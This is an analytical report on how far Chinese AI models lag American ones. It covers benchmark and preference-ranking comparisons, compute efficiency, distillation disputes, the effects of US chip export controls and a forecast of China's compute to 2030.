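| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, all fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

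CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam and estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

On CAISI's capability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

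The gap is much wider on some tests than on others, as these CAISI scores show:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | Public | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 75% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 39% | 32% |
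| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 42% | 44% |

All the models now get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it can no longer separate them. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is useful only for a limited period, and that one fixed set of benchmarks can't track the gap over several years.

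Even within hacking, how Chinese models compare with US ones depends on the test. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws in source code, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

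UK AISI's longest task is a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on it than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't itself at the hacking frontier. UK AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few, and it warns against applying its results to other abilities.

### Why preference rankings show a small gap

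On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Chinese models are close to the top. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came second in web development with 1,593 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,654. Such ratings predict

share of votes for the weaker model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap in points ÷ 400))

so voters should prefer GLM-5.2 about 41 percent of the time. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

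The AI Index 2026 put the top US model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese model in preference ratings, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. That percentage has little meaning because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted votes. If the leading rating was about 1,500, the gap was about 40 points, and voters would choose the Chinese model over the US one 44 percent of the time.

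Voters also judge answers to ordinary requests, which both models may handle well. Preference rankings are therefore good evidence of which products people like, but weak evidence of how well models do the hardest tasks.

Percentages on other tests need the same care. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison from October 2026, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis' index between Claude Fable 5.2 (65) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (47). Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests in its index, so part of that gap may come from the new tests rather than from any change in the models.

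It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability narrowed from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. CAISI's May 2026 chart showed a widening gap in general capability, but Artificial Analysis' index showed a steady one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on that index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware now estimates that tighter chip rules and defences against copying might result in a lag of up to nine months.

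### Open-weight models and Chinese models

The lag of open-weight models can differ from China's lag, though many reports treat them as the same. They overlap because Chinese developers now make most of the leading open-weight models, but some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer may also sell access to a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk, so the open-weight lag can be based on a later release date.

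Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at four months since January 2026. If the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed one is American, this suggests that China's lag on the ECI in that period is four months or less, because a closed Chinese model can only shorten it. The seven-month average covers 2023 to 2025.

Mozilla puts the open-weight lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla measured the lag using the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It promotes open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's.

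### How long a tenth of the compute should take

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better model designs, training data and training methods. A follower with less compute can wait until the level it wants becomes cheap enough:

wait in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

If the compute needed for a fixed level falls threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute waits

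ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

or 25 months. That is several times the measured lag. But the follower also acquires more chips while it waits. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the central estimate for the largest Chinese runs since DeepSeek-V3, the divisor becomes ln(3 × 3.3).

| Leader's advantage in compute | Wait if the follower's compute is fixed | Wait if it grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
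| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months |
| 23 times (Grok 4 and Kimi K3) | 34 months | 16 months |

Over seven months, the two trends together account for a factor of about 3.8. For the lag to be seven months, something else must account for the rest of the compute gap, which is a factor of 2.6 if the leader has ten times the compute and 6 if it has 23 times.

Part of the answer may be that efficiency improves faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's data allow two rough checks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 11 ECI points higher than the original GPT-4 from two years earlier and used about a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.5-fold a year. V3 also beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, with about an eighth of the compute, which implies a far faster fall. This second check is weaker because Epoch AI labels its compute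 figure for Claude speculative.

The largest training run also doesn't always produce the best model. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's compute and scored higher. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 came within about two points of Grok 4 with a hundredth of its compute. GPT-5 is the fairer comparison and makes Qwen3's result somewhat less surprising, since GPT-5 scored 4.7 points more with about 14 times Qwen3's compute.

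### Learning from published methods

A developer that is behind can read how others solved a problem. DeepSeek's reports explain how it reduced communication between chips and used low-precision arithmetic, and any developer can apply those ideas. American developers publish less, but rivals can still learn from a product which approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

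A follower saves compute mostly on experiments. Suppose a leader uses five units of compute to develop a model, one for the final run and four for experiments. A follower that can skip three of the four experimental units needs only two units in total, so its compute goes 2.5 times as far. This helps a developer with a tenth of the leader's total compute, but it doesn't explain how a final run a tenth the size could give the same result.

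Publication can't be the whole explanation, because American developers can read Chinese papers too. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that both sides also train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet text.

### The dispute over copied outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it.

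Distillation needs so little compute that chip controls do almost nothing to prevent it. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. OpenAI charges $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the answers would cost $45,000. Answers from a leading model would cost more, but still very little compared with a large training run.

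It is harder to show how much Chinese models gain from distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploiting software than its other results predict. If American models refuse to write attacks, they provide no answers to copy. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had spent less on training for this skill.

American developers now defend themselves better against distillation, for example by hiding the steps of a model's reasoning, and this is reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. If distillation was important, the lag should lengthen as the defences improve. That effect will be hard to separate from the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which took effect at about the same time.

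### Models tuned to the tests

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's questions, or on similar material, without making it much better at other work. The best evidence that this affects the measured lag comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used questions that developers couldn't have trained on.

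Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions are private.

But secrecy doesn't explain every large gap. The questions in CTF-Archive are public, and the Chinese models still score less than 60 percent of GPT-5.5's score. Both CTF-Archive and PortBench require many steps with software tools, so Chinese models may be weaker at long tasks. Developers also choose which results to publish, which can shorten the apparent lag even without tuning.

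Broad independent tests still show a lag of only about six to eight months, so tuning can't explain most of why the lag is so small. Efficiency gains and growing Chinese compute are the largest part of the explanation. Published methods and distillation probably explain much of the rest, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

### The DeepSeek episode

DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 convinced many people that a developer with few chips could compete at the frontier. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which it valued at $2 an hour:

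2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and reported that R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming. R1's weights were free to download. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

The $5.6 million that many reports presented as the cost of building a frontier model is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the computing hardware for V3's training. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) points out that DeepSeek did not pay this sum and that it was not the cost of the company's research. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and R1's additional training. If the final run is a fifth of the compute needed to develop a model, the compute alone would have cost about $28 million at the same rate.

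The claim about R1 was closer to the truth. R1 came out about a month after o1 and scored 3.3 points lower on the ECI, so it was nearly as good across a broad set of tests. But Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used R1 for economically valuable work.

DeepSeek's next models didn't overtake the American ones. Its V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 154.0, so the gap in points had almost tripled since R1. CAISI then estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind. Other Chinese developers caught up with DeepSeek. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the paid coding work that increased Anthropic's revenue. R1 was strong evidence that a follower could match a new method within months using little compute, but poor evidence that the American lead was about to disappear.

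### What the lag leaves out

Serving a model to millions of users takes many more chips than running a benchmark, which needs only enough for one copy of the model. Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving Kimi K3 has at least 64 chips. Smaller buyers have to settle for less capable models. By Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it.

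The same applies to AI agents. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer have equally good models, and one H100e can run ten agents. The American developer, with a million H100e, can run 10 million agents, while the Chinese developer, with 100,000 H100e, can run 1 million. The lag is zero whether measured in months or points, but the American developer can do ten times as much work.

Cheaper models make up for some of this. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell when it has. Prices reflect profit margins and discounts, so a price 71 times lower doesn't mean the model needs 71 times less compute.

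Research also uses compute. Qian reports that researchers at Chinese companies have less freedom to try new ideas because chips are scarce. She also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024, while pre-training falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. Estimates based on a model's weights and training text therefore miss most of the compute these developers now use.

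Developers in both countries say their models already speed up their research. If so, a developer with more chips can run more research agents, and its advantage may grow with each generation of models. Today's lag wouldn't show this yet, because a model released now reflects experiments its developer ran months ago.

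## Estimating what the controls have changed

The effect of the export controls is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Analysts can't observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. The controls may have worked even if the capability lag is short, because without them Chinese models might have drawn level or taken the lead. A wide gap in compute might also have arisen without the controls, if American companies had outspent Chinese ones anyway.

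Whether the controls have worked also depends on their goal. They could, for example, greatly reduce the number of chips China has while hardly affecting its best model. The US government has never stated the goal clearly, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the desired end state and the measure of success as questions that policy "has yet to resolve".

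### A counterfactual for 2026

Nvidia is a good place to start because it had 90 percent of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman. McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at that time at 20 to 25 percent. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. If China had kept its share, it would have received

23 million × 20 to 25% ≈ 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e

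This is probably too high. Most of the growth in Nvidia's sales since 2023 has come from American companies, so China's share would probably have fallen without any controls. What Chinese companies could afford therefore sets a second limit:

affordable compute = AI investment × share spent on chips ÷ price per H100e

Suppose half of the investment goes to chips. An Nvidia B300 at $40,000 provides about 2.5 H100e, so the price is $16,000 per H100e.

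China actually obtained about 1.5 million H100e in 2026. This total includes 880,000 from Huawei, perhaps 100,000 from other Chinese designers, up to 80,000 from legal imports, and 480,000 from smuggling, assuming it stayed at its 2025 level. The table uses the smaller of the amount China could have afforded and 5.2 million, the middle of the range based on China's old share.

| Chinese AI investment in 2026 | Affordable (million H100e) | Obtained without controls (million) | Lost to the controls (million) |
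|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion, the 2025 level | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| $139 billion, Rhodium's estimate for 2026 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| $200 billion | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The estimated loss varies sevenfold with the budget, and it also depends on the share of the budget spent on chips. If that share was a third, the loss in the middle row would halve, to 1.4 million.

The middle row uses what Chinese companies are investing under the controls, but they might have invested more without the controls. McGuire thinks they spend so little mainly because they can't get chips. If he is right, the last row is closer to the truth. If weak revenue and expensive capital limit their spending instead, the first two rows are better guides.

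The loss can also be estimated from prices. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without sanctions. If so, the same budget would have bought 1.6 times as much without them, or 2.4 million H100e instead of 1.5 million, which puts the loss at 0.9 million. That is a third of the loss in the middle row. For the middle row to be right, Chinese companies would have to be paying almost three times the normal price. This year's prices for H200 and B300 servers in China are closer to three times the normal price than to 60 percent above it, but they cover only the scarcest chips.

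All these figures leave out chips rented abroad, which replaced some of the lost purchases. They also understate how much the controls widened the gap between the US and China. Nvidia can't meet demand in 2026, so most of the chips that Chinese companies didn't get went to other buyers, many of them American.

The calculation removes only the controls on finished AI chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened if the Netherlands had let SMIC buy extreme ultraviolet machines from 2019. It predicts that SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, and that Western competitors would have invested less because SMIC's output would have lowered their profits. China would then have needed far fewer Nvidia chips. This counterfactual may matter more in the long run, but it is hard to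 quantify because it depends on how well SMIC would have used the machines.

### Why early verdicts are unreliable

New rules don't remove chips that are already in China, and those chips stay useful for years. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites Nvidia's statement that even much of its six-year-old Ampere generation, which includes the A100, is sold out in the cloud. A Chinese company that bought A100s in 2020 can therefore probably still make good use of them. Huawei's stockpiles of foreign memory and TSMC dies similarly kept its output up after the supply had stopped.

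Chips designed to comply with the rules delayed the controls' effect further. Under the October 2022 rule, Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s for another year. ChinaTalk counts about 237,000 of them, while *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 790,000. The H20 then supplied inference compute until April 2025.

Turning chips into a model also takes time. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it 14 months after sales of the chip ended in October 2023. The success of V3 and R1 therefore shows that the 2022 rule was weak, but provides almost no evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. With the same delay, the H20 restriction of April 2025 would begin to affect new models only in the summer of 2026.

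Even a strict control reduces the total stock slowly. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and would add 100, 250 and 625 units over three years. A control halves each year's additions:

| End of year | Stock without the control | Stock with the control | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| 2 | 450 | 275 | 39% |
| 3 | 1,075 | 588 | 45% |

If developers need a year to turn compute into a model, the models they release at the end of the second year reflect a shortfall of only 25 percent.

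CSIS therefore recommends judging the controls over two periods. In the short run, it expected China to combine smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips into clusters as large as American ones. By 2030, it expected this approach to stop working, because a single leading model might need millions of chips. The short-run forecast now looks too favourable to China, because the largest Chinese sites researchers have found are far smaller than Colossus 2. However, CSIS also warns that China might hide large clusters for a year or two.

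Frequent policy changes make the effect even harder to isolate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The terms for selling one chip, the H20, changed twice between April and July 2025. A model released in 2026 may depend on chips bought under three or four different sets of rules.

### The case that the controls slowed China

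McGuire and Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argue that the controls are working because China's chips are falling further behind. McGuire estimates that the best American chips had about five times the processing performance of Huawei's best in late 2025 and will have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that, without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent by 2028.

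A widening gap alone doesn't show that the controls caused it, since Nvidia would have improved its chips anyway. The controls on equipment and memory have the clearest effect, because they limit the machines SMIC can buy and the memory Huawei can buy, and shortages of both hold back Huawei's output. AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion about the equipment.

Chinese developers also say they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025, DeepSeek again described access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire. After R1's release, the company restricted access to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

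These statements carry some weight because they contradict Huawei's claim that China has largely overcome the restrictions. But a developer that trails its rivals has a reason to blame outside forces, and none of the statements includes an estimate of how much better the developer's models would be with more chips.

According to a leak in July 2026, Liang told investors in a private meeting that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham calculates that these chips could handle all of DeepSeek's current inference for paying customers and much of its post-training. This gives both sides some support, since it shows that Chinese chips can already run a major developer's service, but also how small the supply is. The 16,000 chips equal only about 8,000 H100e, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end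 of 2025.

The controls have probably limited China's influence abroad as well. McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Without the controls, Chinese cloud companies could have bought Nvidia chips and competed with American companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, though with much less money to spend.

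The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes Sanders, who says the controls are effective even with today's smuggling because they impose "a large differential cost". By that standard, defenders of the controls don't have to show that they stopped Chinese AI, and the evidence that they are effective is fairly strong. Even in the lowest row of the 2026 calculation, China obtained 25 percent less compute than it would have without the controls.

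### The case that they failed or backfired

The short capability lag is the best evidence for critics of the controls. Nvidia says restricting the H20 didn't slow Chinese AI and only hurt American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. Nvidia has an interest in saying so. But AI Frontiers, which says the equipment controls worked, also concluded in July 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in Chinese models.

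One reply is that in July 2025 the leading Chinese models still depended on chips that the rules had allowed, so it was too early to judge the stricter controls. Another is that benchmark scores don't show how many users a company can serve, where AI Frontiers thought the chip shortage might matter most.

*Efficiency.* In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued that better software and modelling techniques had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect, citing Hunyuan-Large, a model that Tencent could run on H20s. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also presents DeepSeek's work on H800s as innovation under constraint. Cunningham takes a middle position, arguing that the controls raise costs but increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models rather than whether they can build them.

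Using weaker chips is expensive, though. An H20 cost about $12,000 and provides 0.15 H100e, so a developer paid about $80,000 per H100e, five times as much as with the B300. American developers can also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish. If a method halves the compute needed for a given result, developers with 10,000 and 100,000 chips both get twice as much from them, and the larger one keeps its tenfold advantage. The controls help China in this way only if they lead its developers to find methods that their rivals are slow to copy.

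Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that China will develop its own chips more effectively without American ones. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026.

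A rising domestic share can mean that imports have fallen. Suppose China would have bought 4 million H100e without controls, 1 million of them Chinese-made. If the controls cut imports from 3 million to 1.2 million and domestic output rises to 1.2 million, the domestic share doubles from 25 to 50 percent, while total purchases fall by 40 percent.

Critics also have to show that the controls caused the growth in domestic output. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, which only took shape after 2019. This fits CSIS's figures, which show Chinese capacity for older types of chip growing four times as fast as global demand from 2014 to 2025.

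The controls give Huawei more customers but deprive it of foreign memory and machines. As long as memory is the bottleneck, extra customers can't raise Huawei's output much this year, but they do bring in money for new factories. In 2026 ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, whose shares rose by nearly 500 percent on their first day of trading. If the controls backfire, it will probably be through investment of this kind, and the results will take years to appear.

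There is less evidence about Chinese toolmakers. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips by 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Nvidia's denser manufacturing processes as out of Huawei's reach.

Del Sozzo and colleagues add that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, so they think continued investment in innovation is a better way to stay ahead. This is a strong objection to a policy of keeping AI from China permanently, but a weaker one if the aim is a lead of a few years while AI is advancing quickly.

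ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that losing the Chinese market would reduce American chipmakers' revenue and, as a result, the research that keeps them ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts Nvidia's lost sales at $8 billion in one quarter.

In 2026 those losses are much smaller than they look, because Nvidia can sell almost everything it makes to buyers outside China. IFP reports that in March Nvidia expected to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand. A chip that it can't sell in China therefore goes to another buyer a little sooner. ITIF's argument will become stronger if supply catches up with demand.

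IFP also doubts that selling American chips to China would hold Huawei back. It expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the United States allows, and Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway.

### What studies of companies can measure

Economists usually estimate the effect of a restriction with a difference-in-differences design:

effect = change in restricted companies − change in comparable unrestricted ones

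If restricted companies' revenue grows by 10 percent and that of similar unrestricted companies by 25 percent, the estimated effect of the restrictions is minus 15 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the restrictions.

In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues examine American companies after the Commerce Department bars exports to some of their Chinese customers. They track changes in supply chains and outcomes such as employment and bank lending, and find "significant costs" for the companies whose technology the controls are meant to protect. They also find that Chinese companies respond strategically.

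*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It estimates the effects on companies from the 2014 restrictions on Russia, which made American companies less likely to export the targeted goods there. Russia was never a major market for AI chips, so the result is a poor guide to what Nvidia loses in China.

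There is less evidence on the Chinese side. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, apply the method to the finances of all the restricted and unrestricted companies they could find in Moody's Orbis database. Chinese companies produce fewer and lower-quality patents after the United States puts them on the Entity List, which suggests that the controls do harm. Other suppliers can benefit. Trade records show that US controls on semiconductor products reduced American chip exports to China, while the European Union and Japan exported more chipmaking equipment.

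*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The paper takes this as a sign that the controls strengthened competitors. That would follow if the affected companies were Chinese, but if they were American sellers, the result would weaken ITIF's argument that lost sales reduce research.

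None of these studies can show what the controls did to AI capability. The chip thresholds apply to every company in China, so there are no unrestricted Chinese developers to compare against. American developers are a poor substitute because their revenue and access to capital are so different. Revenue and patents are also weak measures of a model's quality. Finally, only a handful of Chinese companies train leading models, which is too few for reliable statistics.

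Even where a comparison group exists, it may gain from the restriction. Suppose two equally large groups of companies would both have grown by 20 percent, but customers move from the restricted group to the other, so the restricted group grows by 10 percent and the other by 30. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of minus 20 percentage points, although together they have lost no growth. This could easily happen with AI chips if buyers switch from a restricted Chinese designer to an unrestricted one.

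### The H200 decision as a test

President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 let both sides test their predictions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called it "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision, partly on the grounds that AI progress had reached a plateau. That premise now looks wrong, since leading American models have continued to improve quickly in 2026.

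IFP estimated how many chips the January 2026 rule would allow. It started with 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and assumed that half were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. The rule limits China to half the American total:

4.3 million × 50% × 75% × 50% ≈ 806,000

IFP's own figure is 787,500, plus 29,600 of AMD's MI325X. It allows for a total of up to one million in case sales were higher than it assumed. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the limit at about 890,000. Before the rule came out, McGuire considered exports of three million.

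The table compares each figure with the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated for April 2026, with the 1.8 million of those that Chinese companies didn't rent, and with Huawei's expected output for the year.

| H200s exported | Added to all compute | Added to compute not rented | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output | Cost at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890,000 | 32% | 49% | 1.0 | $24 billion |
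| 1 million | 36% | 56% | 1.1 | $27 billion |
| 3 million | 107% | 167% | 3.4 | $81 billion |

IAPS says the 890,000 chips in its forecast would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline, which implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100e. IFP says one million chips would provide about four times as much compute as China could make in the year, which implies domestic output of about 250,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000. The chips would still have been a large addition, but both forecasts overstated their effect.

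The rule did not permit the three-million scenario, because American customers would have needed to receive six million H200s first, and IFP's figures imply that they had received about 1.6 million. The chips would also have cost 58 percent of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, before any spending on buildings, networks or power.

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP. These orders are strong evidence against the claim that Chinese chips had made the controls irrelevant. But Beijing held back most of the imports, and the chips delivered so far have added at most a few percent to China's compute.

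Beijing restricted the same chips, so relaxing the controls didn't cause the quick transformation of China's compute that supporters of the controls had feared. Beijing also protected its chipmakers, as IFP had predicted, although supporters of sales had hoped to keep China dependent on American technology. The original controls may still have had a substantial effect, because Beijing's policy in 2026 may itself be partly a response to them. Without them, Chinese companies might have gone on buying Nvidia chips freely.

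Exports can also reduce American compute. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. This loss applies only to newly made chips, and only if memory suppliers can't increase production. Nvidia already had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more in early 2026. If it had exported all of them, American customers would have lost at most about 425,000 H100e of B200 production, plus any H200s they would have bought from the stock.

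## Forecasting national compute to 2030

To forecast a country's compute, an analyst starts with the chips it has, subtracts those that will wear out, and adds those it will buy, make or smuggle, along with the compute it will rent abroad. For China, plausible inputs give 7 to 9 million H100e at the end of 2028, about twice as many as at the end of 2026. US compute will probably grow at least fourfold in those two years, so the gap between the two countries widens under all three policies modelled below.

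### The model

Rented chips need separate treatment because estimates of them give a level, the number rented at a certain date, while imports and output are yearly additions. The model therefore has two lines:

chips in China next year = chips this year × (1 − share retired) + legal imports + domestic output + smuggled chips

compute available = chips in China + chips rented abroad

Adding the whole rented amount every year would count the same chips again and again.

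China had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If 5 percent wear out each year, and 2026 brings 0.08 million in legal imports, 0.98 million in domestic output and 0.48 million in smuggled chips, the year ends with

1.7 × 0.95 + 0.08 + 0.98 + 0.48 ≈ 3.2 million H100e

Renting adds perhaps 0.6 million, for a total of 3.8 million.

The next table gives the inputs for 2027 and 2028, in millions of H100e. In cells with two figures, the first is for 2027 and the second for 2028.

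| Input | Controls as they stand | Remote access closed in practice | H200-class sales allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share retired each year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Legal imports per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Domestic output | 1.1, then 1.8 | 1.1, then 1.8 | 1.1, then 1.8 |
| Smuggled chips per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Rented at the end of the year | 0.8, then 1.0 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.8, then 1.0 |

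Domestic output has the best evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. This assumes CXMT expands from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Interpolating along the same schedule gives about 0.5 million H100e for 2027. For Huawei chips with cheaper memory, such as the 950PR, the model adds 0.4 million in 2027 and 0.5 million in 2028. For other Chinese designers, it adds 0.2 million in 2027 and 0.3 million in 2028. Output barely rises in 2027 because Huawei will have used up its stockpile of foreign memory.

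The other inputs are assumptions. Under the first policy, Beijing continues to admit few American chips, and Washington approves some licences for rented capacity. The second policy also bars Chinese tenants from data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule doesn't do, so only small rentals remain. The third requires both governments to agree. Washington would also have to raise its ceiling on H200 sales, which is roughly 0.9 million in total, because the model includes 2 million over two years, about as many as Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026. With legal chips available, smuggling falls but doesn't stop, because some buyers still want Blackwells.

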